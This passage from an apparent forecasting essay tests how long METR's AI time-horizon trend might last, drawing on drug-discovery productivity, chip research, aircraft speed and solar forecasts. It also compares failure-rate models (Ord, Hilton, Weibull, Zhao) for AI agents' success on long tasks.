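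The paper treats the loss of easy discoveries, or "low-hanging fruit", as a separate explanation and doubts that it is the main one. The industry was taking up only four or five new biological targets a year, and the available estimates suggested that enough remained to last for decades. In the Beatles problem, many possible drugs may remain undiscovered, but existing drugs make them less valuable. A chart of drugs per dollar looks the same in either case, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring the loss of easy discoveries from a curve alone. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* considers the paper relevant to science as a whole.

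Two of the four causes have no real counterpart in METR's trend. A new model gets full credit for a task even if an older model already does it cheaply, and no regulator has to approve the result. But AI companies can certainly respond to a problem by spending more money. They can also rely too much on cheap tests, a kind of mistake that Scannell has since come to see as central to the decline in drug research.

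The main bottleneck in drug discovery may be how accurately laboratory tests and disease models predict results in patients, according to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that when good drugs are rare among the candidates, raising the correlation between a test's results and patients' outcomes by 0.1 can be worth as much as running ten or even a hundred times as many tests. In their version of the low-hanging-fruit argument, a laboratory test that predicts well soon leads to good drugs, so that disease needs less research and the work left is on diseases for which nobody has a good test.

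AI developers can have a similar problem. They can score millions of attempts at a programming exercise, but if success at the exercise poorly predicts success at a month of research, making the exercise slightly more predictive may help them more than scoring a huge number of attempts.

### A recovery after 2010

The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending stopped falling around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), led by Michael Ringel with Scannell as a co-author, found that it had begun to rise. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2009 and 44 a year from 2015 to 2019, while research spending grew but did not double.

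Ringel and his co-authors credited much of the recovery to better information, including human genetic evidence about which targets matter in a disease. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases and particular kinds of cancer, where few older drugs compete and small trials are often enough. Of the 59 new drugs approved in 2018, 34 were for rare diseases. The recovery would probably look smaller if measured by health gained per dollar, since a count of approvals weights a drug for a few thousand patients the same as one for a hundred million.

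Even so, the reversal counts against a simple version of the low-hanging-fruit objection. If researchers had only been using up a fixed stock of discoveries, productivity would have kept falling. Instead, better methods and a change of research direction ended a 60-year decline. By 2010, an extrapolation of Eroom's law rested on more data than METR's trend does today, and it also failed, though drug discovery did better than its trend predicted while single-processor speed did worse.

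### Disputes over ideas and effort

Critics of Bloom and colleagues have mostly objected to their definition of an idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows how much the Moore's law result depends on it. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume, but rose 64,197-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large because the number of transistors added each year grew more than a millionfold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Both definitions fit the same transistor counts. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the use of the percentage definition as the benchmark.

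Guzey and colleagues add that the definition changes from case to case. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. On that measure, research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of 1.2 to 25. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, but for crops they use percentages. If researchers choose the unit so that past progress looks steady, the measured output of ideas is roughly constant in every case. Measured productivity then depends almost entirely on the number of researchers. Because that number nearly always grows, measured productivity nearly always falls.

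This is a fair criticism of the paper's title and of its claim to have found the same thing everywhere, but it matters much less for forecasting. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title, and anyone extending an exponential trend needs to answer that question. On their figures, exponential growth is getting harder to achieve for chips, however one defines an idea.

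The choice of unit makes a similar difference in AI. The time horizon took six years to reach one hour and then grew by another 26 hours in 21 months, though METR measured the later figure on different tasks. AI research became far more productive if we count progress in hours added, but the gain is much smaller if we count doublings, and computing power and staff may have grown by more than that.

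The critics' other main argument is that case studies of single technologies can't show whether progress in general is getting harder, because research in each field may have diminishing returns while new fields keep opening. A century ago, economists would have studied mechanical gears or relays and missed the transistor. Bloom made a similar point in an interview, where he called it obvious that individual areas slow down and asked whether enough new ones appear to compensate.

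This is relevant to METR's trend because a time horizon isn't tied to any one technique. It is more like the cost of a calculation, which kept falling as relays gave way to vacuum tubes and then to transistors, than like the number of transistors on a chip. When returns from one way of training models diminish, developers can switch to another, as they did when they turned to reinforcement learning, and METR's curve will include the gains from both. Progress from a single technique, such as training on more text, would probably look more like the record for chips.

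Bloom and colleagues answer the argument about new fields by looking at the whole economy, where research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. An essay in the magazine Asterisk disputes that this shows ideas are getting harder to find, because an idea raises productivity only after companies have turned it into a product and customers have adopted it. If researchers bred better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the method would show a shortage of ideas.

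Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to separate the two steps by counting patents. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. An increase in patents also raised a firm's growth by as much as before, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for had declined. Asterisk reports that, in the 2025 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, though the data are too variable to rule out no change.

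Trivial patents do not seem to explain this result. The same study counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, and found three times as many per dollar as in 1977. Patents are an imperfect measure, because changes in the law and in company strategy affect how readily firms file them. But the study makes it harder to treat slow economic growth as proof that researchers are running out of ideas.

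Adding up companies' research budgets also overstates the effort that moves the whole field forward if much of what one company gains comes from overtaking another. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns a firm gets from its own research rose sharply, that research became obsolete faster, and that rivalry between firms increased.

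Chip makers compete in this way too, and their research budgets also pay for work that doesn't raise transistor counts, such as saving power and designing new products. The 18-fold figure could therefore be too high. But even if half of the 2014 effort had nothing to do with transistor counts, the rest would still be nine times the early-1970s level. Research productivity very likely fell, though it is uncertain by how much.

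### If the effort stopped growing

Each doubling in chips took only 14% more research effort than the last, so the trend would have slowed gradually if effort had stopped growing. For AI, the increase is probably much larger. Until 2025, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about as often as the time horizon did. If computing power is the right measure of effort, each doubling of the horizon took about twice as much effort as the last, so q is about 2.

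The table applies both values to the November 2026 horizon of 27 hours, assuming that the first doubling takes 3.6 months and that effort stops growing.

| Extra effort needed for each doubling | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 14%, as in chips | 11 months | 32 months |
| 100%, as AI training suggests | 19 months | 22 years |

If q is 2, the horizon gains the same number of hours every month, and month-long tasks arrive about nine months later than on the constant trend. This value is only a rough guide, because better algorithms also contributed to past growth and the horizon has recently doubled faster than in the years used for this estimate.

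AI companies are still adding computing power and staff, but it is less clear how long they can do so at the current pace. The chip industry took more than 40 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, a growth rate that a prosperous industry can afford for decades. The computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every six to ten months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace it rises 18-fold in two to three and a half years. Cheaper and faster chips cover part of the increase, and developers have to pay for the rest.

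## Aircraft speed and solar power: a trend that stopped and one that was expected to

Single processors almost stopped getting faster, but chip makers could still put extra transistors to other uses. Growth in aircraft speed stopped more completely. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at an airspeed of roughly 50 km/h in 1903, and by 1913 the official speed record was 204 km/h. The record kept rising until July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h. No crewed jet has officially flown faster in the fifty years since.

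### A forecast from 1956

The last column of the table extends a line that a forecaster could have drawn in 1956 through the 1913 and 1956 records. The line rises 5.3% a year, doubling every 13.4 years.

| Year | Aircraft | Official record (km/h) | Line drawn in 1956 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 204 | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 429 | 340 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 755 | 760 |
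| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 | 1,070 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,822 | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 | 2,920 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,530 | 5,220 |
| 2026 | no new record | 3,530 | 70,000 |

The line fits four decades of speed records fairly well. It was below the actual record in 1965 but almost 50% above it by 1976. Extended to today, it gives a speed well above the 40,000 km/h that a spacecraft needs to leave Earth.

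The aircraft speed record grew fastest shortly before the trend ended. It doubled between October 1953 and December 1959, in less than half the usual time, and extrapolating from that pace would have given more than 16,000 km/h by 1976. METR's trend has also steepened recently, and the aircraft record is a good reason not to treat that as a sign that growth will last.

Airliners followed a similar path at lower speeds. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h, a rise of 4.6% a year. At that rate, airliners would have reached 2,180 km/h in the late 1970s. Concorde, which cruised at that speed, started carrying passengers in 1976, so the trend seemed to be holding. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. New airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h.

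### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes the aircraft speed record as the work of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better kind replaced it. Propeller tips move faster than the aircraft, so they reach the speed of sound first and lose efficiency. The fastest piston-engined aircraft today is only 13% faster than the record-holder of 1939. Someone who had studied propellers in 1939 could have predicted their limit correctly and still been wrong about how fast aircraft would fly, because jets were about to take over.

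Near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height, the air ahead of an aircraft can't move aside in time, so shock waves form and drag rises sharply. A modern airliner produces about 18 times as much lift as drag, while Concorde produced about 7 times as much at full speed. Since an aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by this ratio, Concorde needed about two and a half times as much thrust per tonne.

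Heat is a further obstacle. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop warms up to

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 · M²)

where T is the outside temperature in kelvins and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. With outside air at −57°C, this gives −25°C for an ordinary airliner, 117°C at twice the speed of sound and about 420°C at the Blackbird's record speed. Concorde's aluminium could not have stood much more heat. The Blackbird was built mostly of titanium, and its engines could not take in air hotter than 427°C.

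Higher speeds were still possible. The rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA jet reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. But few customers wanted to pay for such speeds. Missiles and satellites took over much of the work that air forces had wanted very fast aircraft for. For passengers, each doubling of speed saves half as many hours as the last. Going from 900 to 1,800 km/h cuts about three hours from a flight between London and New York, and the next doubling would save an hour and a half. Concorde burned about as much fuel on that route as a jumbo jet with four times as many seats.

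Noise also limited where supersonic airliners could fly. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flight over land.

A careful forecaster in 1965 could have known about the drag, the heat and the noise, though hardly about the oil crisis of 1973. But knowing about these obstacles wasn't enough to predict when the trend would end. Engineers had known since the 1930s that drag rises near the speed of sound, yet military jets went on to reach three times that speed, while airliners stayed just below the speed of sound. Both faced the same physics, but air forces would pay for the extra thrust and the titanium, and most airline passengers would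 not. For AI, the value of further progress therefore matters as much as its difficulty. Longer time horizons may not lose value the way speed did, since a system that can do a month's work should be worth far more to an employer than one that can do only a day's.

### Solar power and the forecasts that kept flattening

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* that governments and companies use for planning. For two decades its projections of solar power were much too low. Even Greenpeace's scenarios were too low. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA predicted growth of 16–32% a year from 1998 to 2010, while actual growth averaged 38%. Growth of 19% a year, which is within the predicted range, multiplies capacity almost sixfold in ten years, and growth of 38% multiplies it 25-fold.

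In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity worldwide for 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world passed that level around the end of 2016. The main scenario in the agency's 2018 outlook had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Developers added 664 GW in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. That slightly exceeded the peak in the agency's ambitious 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, put that peak at 657 GW a year, in 2040.

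The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra made a well-known chart of these misses. His colleague Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* that each new edition started from the latest real figure, which rose every year, and then kept yearly additions about level.

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) defends the agency's projections on the grounds that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario assumed the policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and governments kept adopting more ambitious ones. China raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW at the end of 2016, according to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Energy models also gave too little weight to falling costs. Creutzig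 notes that solar modules became about 23% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, which encouraged people to install more. The projections therefore left out good reasons to expect growth to continue.

Extending the exponential would not have worked well either. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to data up to 2015 and projected solar's share of the world's electricity in 2023. The exponential gave 12%, a logistic curve gave 1.5%, and their own model gave 4.8%. The actual share was 5.3%. Their model uses the experience of individual countries, where growth often comes in bursts after policy changes, with steadier stretches in between.

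Growth has slowed. RenewEconomy reports that yearly installations rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of new solar in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By 30 November 2026 it had cut its forecast to 556 GW, 15% below its count for 2025. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes this to a glut of midday power and a policy change in China, where developers now have to compete in auctions instead of getting fixed payments.

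The IEA's latest forecast is for 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is about 600 GW a year, so the agency is again predicting flat annual additions. It may be right this time, but its flat forecasts from 2002 onward were wrong for more than twenty years.

### The argument from slowdowns called too early

Alexander's essay uses the solar projections to attack a common reply to forecasts of AI progress, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". Alexander accepts that this is true, but points out that it leaves the timing open. The essay lists three slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. The IEA kept predicting that solar deployment would level off, and it kept growing. The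 third is a levelling-off curve that a team at Wharton fitted to METR's data in early 2026. Alexander overstates the solar case by claiming that deployment grows at the same rate every year, but is right that the IEA was far too pessimistic.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will level off below some worrying level should explain what drives progress and why it will run out. Someone who treats AI as a black box should instead use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version the essay uses, a trend that is a years old has a chance of

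a/(a + s)

of lasting at least s more years. Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress, which gives a 78% chance of at least two more and a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

This is a fair challenge to people who draw an S-curve without justifying it. But the best reply is that both sides need a causal account, because a trend alone is little evidence of whether it will continue. Lindy's law gives the same odds to any two trends of the same age, whatever drives them. In 1965 it would have given the growth of the air speed record, then 52 years old, an 83% chance of lasting another 11 years. An engineer who knew how hot the Blackbird got would have had good reason to give lower odds.

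At the recent pace, AI would reach month-long tasks about 9.5 months after November 2026. The chance that the trend ends before then also depends on when the trend began. It is about one in ten if the trend began in 2019, but about one in five if the relevant trend is the faster one that began around 2024.

Alexander would accept part of this reply. He says that understanding a process is the best way to predict it, and he offers Lindy's law only for cases where we know very little about the process. AI is somewhere in between, since forecasters know a fair amount about the limits on computing power but much less about how soon researchers will run out of better methods.

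A list of slowdowns predicted too early is also weak evidence of how often trends last, because Alexander chose the cases by their outcomes. An equally good list of counterexamples could include air speed after 1965, single-processor performance after 2003 and BloombergNEF's 753 GW figure for solar. Estimating a base rate requires a sample chosen without regard to outcome.

### Testing the method on dozens of technologies

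Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The records cover between 10 and 39 years. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to a past date and compared its predictions with what happened afterward, a method called hindcasting.

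They tried six formulas, including a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. The most complicated formulas fitted the past well but tended to predict worse. Errors grew the further ahead they forecast, as the ranges in their forecast for household solar electricity show. Using data up to 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11.

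The two laws performed so similarly because production grew exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows at a rate g and cost falls as production to the power −w, then cost falls at a constant rate of w·g per year, as Moore's law predicts. The laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test the difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction. Past trends in other technologies are therefore weak evidence about what happens to AI progress if computing power and research effort stop growing at their current pace.

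Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. METR fits a straight line, which treats a good year as a temporary departure from the trend. In a random walk, a good or bad year has a permanent effect, so forecasts extend the trend from the latest point instead of from a fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

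If m yearly changes are available to estimate the drift, the typical size of the error τ years ahead is about

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from new shocks. The second comes from having estimated the wrong growth rate, and since it grows with the square of the distance, it dominates in the long run. With six yearly changes, the two are equal six years ahead.

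The paper tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about 40% larger than the simplest version of the formula implies, because a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Up to 11 years ahead, progress was not significantly slower or faster than forecast. Beyond that it was slightly slower, though there was less data. Forecasts also improved as the model used more years of past data, up to 16, which suggests that growth rates were fairly stable.

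For a technology with a decent record, then, a constant growth rate is a sensible central guess for several years ahead, with a wide margin on both sides. Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by 10% a year, which implied about 27 cents a watt in 2024. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt by then, which was still inside the forecast's 95% range. In an appendix, they also extended the growth of solar energy and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied about 9% of electricity, or less than 4% of all energy by the paper's rule of thumb. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

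### What six years of data can support

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far off AI forecasts should be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less evenly, with K at about three quarters of the yearly growth rate. If AI is similar, the growth rate cancels out when the error is converted into time, and the typical error in a date is about

0.76 · √(τ + τ²/m) years

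METR's March 2025 forecast used six years of data to look a little over four years ahead, so its typical error should be about two years. An 80% interval would then be more than five years wide, while METR's was a little over two. After 21 months, the formula implies a typical error of 1.1 years. Progress was about a year ahead of the forecast by then, an ordinary miss by the standards of other technologies.

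The recent doubling time of 3.6 months rests on less than three years of data. With m = 3, the predicted date for month-long tasks, 9.5 months from November 2026, has a typical error of about nine months. The date for year-long tasks, 22 months away, has a typical error of about 16 months. These error estimates are probably too small, because they leave out the extra 40%. They also depend on extrapolating the relationship between growth and K well beyond the data. The fastest-improving technology in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a little more than half each year, while AI time horizons now grow about tenfold a year.

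The samples also favour trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap, and people seldom keep such records for a product that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, so those records end just before the oil crisis, which could have disrupted the trends.

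Both studies measure cost, but a time horizon measures what a system can do, so it is more like an aircraft's speed than the price of a ticket. Flying kept getting cheaper after it stopped getting faster. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s, so a database of unit costs would have counted aviation among the trends that continued.

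## Toby Ord's failure-rate model: what success on short tasks implies for long ones

Extending a trend doesn't explain why an AI system that can do a day's work should fail at a month's, but a constant failure rate might. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions, is equally likely to go irrecoverably wrong in every hour of a task, with hours measured by how long the work would take a human.

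### A half-life for AI agents

Suppose a task is a series of steps, and failing any step ruins the whole attempt. If an agent gets through an hour's worth of steps with probability s, and failures in different hours are independent, it gets through t hours with probability s^t. With h as the length at which that probability is one half, this becomes

p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so an agent's time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so working for another day doesn't extend its horizon from one day to two.

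The formula has only one unknown, so an agent's 50% horizon, h, determines its horizon at every other success rate. The horizon for success rate p is h · ln(p)/ln(0.5), which makes the 80% horizon 0.32 of h, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. All of these horizons double in the same amount of time, which would explain why METR found almost the same doubling time for its 50% and 80% horizons.

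The failure rate is ln 2 divided by the horizon h, so doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate. A model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of failing in any given hour of work. For a one-month horizon, that chance would have to fall to about 0.4%, so developers would have to eliminate about five in six of the remaining failures.

### A 27-hour model and a month-long task

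Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them 3.1 times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, for example, was 15 minutes, four times shorter than its 50% horizon. Ord thought the measured ratios were close enough to his model's, given how noisy the data were. His curve also seemed to fit about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

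The two curves differ far more on tasks well beyond the horizon. A month-long task is 6.2 times as long as the 27-hour horizon of November 2026, so a constant failure rate gives a success rate of 2^(−6.2), or 1.4%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the slope β of the logistic curve is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86, and the success rate is

p = 1/(1 + (167/27)^0.86) = 17%

The model would complete 14% of month-long tasks if the gap between the horizons were fourfold, and 20% if it were sixfold. So it either almost never completes a month-long task or completes about one in six.

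A logistic curve fits figures for AI agents on research tasks at OpenAI better than a constant failure rate does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so agents would have succeeded at only 21% of the longer tasks in October and 5% in March. Starting from the same success rates on the shorter tasks, a logistic curve with β at 0.86 predicts 32% and 14%, close to OpenAI's estimates.

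### Hilton's alternative and Ord's revision

The AI researcher Jacob Hilton offered another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more steps, but it is also more likely to contain a particularly hard one. In Hilton's model, the task and the agent both draw random numbers. The task gets more draws the longer it is, the agent gets more draws the more capable it is, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Since every draw is equally likely to be the highest, the agent's chance of success is its share of the draws:

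p(success) = h/(h + t)

This is METR's logistic curve with β fixed at 1, which makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. Hilton compared this with METR's results for 14 AI models and found β between 0.71 and 1.13. Most values were slightly below 1, as one would expect if errors in the measured task lengths flatten the curve.

Hilton argued that Ord's model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and that Hilton's own model leaves out failures at steps other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have an agent face steps of varying difficulty one after another. He regarded the constant failure rate as a first approximation and expected something better to replace it.

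In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

p(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, while the people METR timed had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but k had hardly changed.

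The table applies each curve to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 23 minutes | 8.7 hours | 1.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.4 minutes | 4.1 hours | 13% |
| Hilton's model | 16 minutes | 6.8 hours | 14% |
| Logistic, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 8 minutes | 5.4 hours | 17% |

The curves that predict a fair chance of the model completing a month-long task also predict lower reliability on short ones. Ord noted that METR's data were not enough to determine the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

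METR (2026) tested several types of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most other versions of the logistic. With the common slope, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the 27-hour model's curve has the same shape, 17% is a reasonable estimate for that model.

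But this estimate depends heavily on how models do on easy tasks. METR's suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so it provided little information about how often the best models succeed on very long tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A gap that wide implies that the success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, and so is high even on very long tasks.

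A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fitted success curve and make a model look better at long tasks. METR showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A success rate for month-long tasks that comes from such a curve therefore deserves little trust.

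### When tasks differ in difficulty

Ord's revision seems to imply that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't show this, because the success rate at each length is an average over tasks that vary in difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a model has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and 112 hours on the other half, the easy ones. The failure rate is constant within every task. Averaged over both kinds, the model's 50% horizon is 27 hours, its 80% horizon is about 6.5 hours, and it completes 18% of month-long tasks. These figures look like METR's logistic curve, but they arise because the model completes 36% of the easy month-long tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

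METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third, which suggests that tasks do differ this much. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, two attempts at the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. With the split METR found, and an average success rate of 50% on the remaining tasks, both attempts would succeed more than 40% of the time.

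Zhao used repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task does. If the rate falls as the task goes on, an agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a two-hour task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so it should complete two-hour tasks more often than it succeeds twice at one-hour tasks.

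Zhao found no clear case of a falling failure rate in METR's public data. The data suggested that the rate rises during a task for the five best models tested on the original suite and for nine of the ten best on the newer suite, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, which may well be false. A rising rate could mean that errors build up, or just that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need.

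Thirty month-long tasks would probably be enough to tell whether the 27-hour model's success rate is closer to 1.4%, as a constant failure rate predicts, or 17%, as the logistic curve predicts. With one attempt at each task, the model would most likely complete none in the first case and about five in the second. But having one person do each task would take about 5,000 hours, twice as long as all the timed attempts for METR's original suite. Researchers can run a quicker version of the test with weaker models, for example by giving six-hour tasks to a model with a one-hour horizon. To learn whether the failure rate changes within a task, they would need to run the same task at several lengths, many times each.

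### Rare failures as the harder fruit

Failure rates make the low-hanging-fruit objection more precise. An agent's failure rate is the sum of the rates of many separate causes. Developers find and fix the common causes first, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare.

Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating useless actions caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 2 of o1's 32. If the failure rate is constant, eliminating this cause would have made GPT-4's horizon 63% longer, but o1's only 7% longer. To keep the growth rate constant, developers would have to fix rare causes much faster than they fixed common ones, or find improvements that remove many causes at once.

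Rare causes of failure are also hard to find on short tasks. A fault that occurs once in 500 hours of work ruins 1.6% of eight-hour attempts, so a developer could easily miss it, but it ruins 28% of month-long attempts.

If developers can't fix some causes at all, the horizon has a ceiling. Suppose the fixable failures shrink exponentially over time while the others stay at a rate c:

h(t) = ln 2/(c + b · exp(−r·t))

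Here b is the starting rate of the fixable failures. The horizon follows the S-shaped growth curve, levelling off at ln 2/c. If unfixable failures happened once in 200 hours (c = 1/200), the horizon could never exceed 139 hours, so AI would not reach a one-month horizon. At a horizon of 27 hours, those failures would already make up about a fifth of the total and would have slowed growth by about a fifth. METR has reported no slowdown, but its estimates are too noisy to rule out one of that size.

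Uneven progress would also slow the trend. In the example with two kinds of task, if developers raised the half-life on the easy kind from 112 to 1,000 hours but made no progress on the hard kind, the 50% horizon would rise only from 27 to 49 hours, less than one doubling. This is a real risk if developers can train models well on tasks with checkable answers but poorly on the rest.

### Noticing and repairing errors

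Ord's model assumes that a failed step ends the attempt, but a programmer who introduces a bug often notices when a test fails and then fixes it. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate m and repairs a fraction f of them in time, its failure rate is

m · (1 − f)

Raising f from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate and doubles the horizon, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The improvement can also cover rare mistakes that developers have never seen, which is the best answer to the claim that developers must fix an ever longer list of causes one by one. But the next doubling requires raising f to 97.5%, which may not be as easy.

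If f stays the same throughout a task, repair lowers the failure rate, but the rate is still constant. Failures stop being independent when earlier work affects the chance of later ones. For example, an agent that writes good tests in the first hour is more likely to catch a mistake in the tenth. An agent may also miss a mistake in the first hour and spend the next nine building on it.

Kwa and colleagues found that later models were much better at adapting to mistakes, but people may still be better. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would have reduced their success rate to 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the figures combine people of different ability, which would produce a similar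 pattern.

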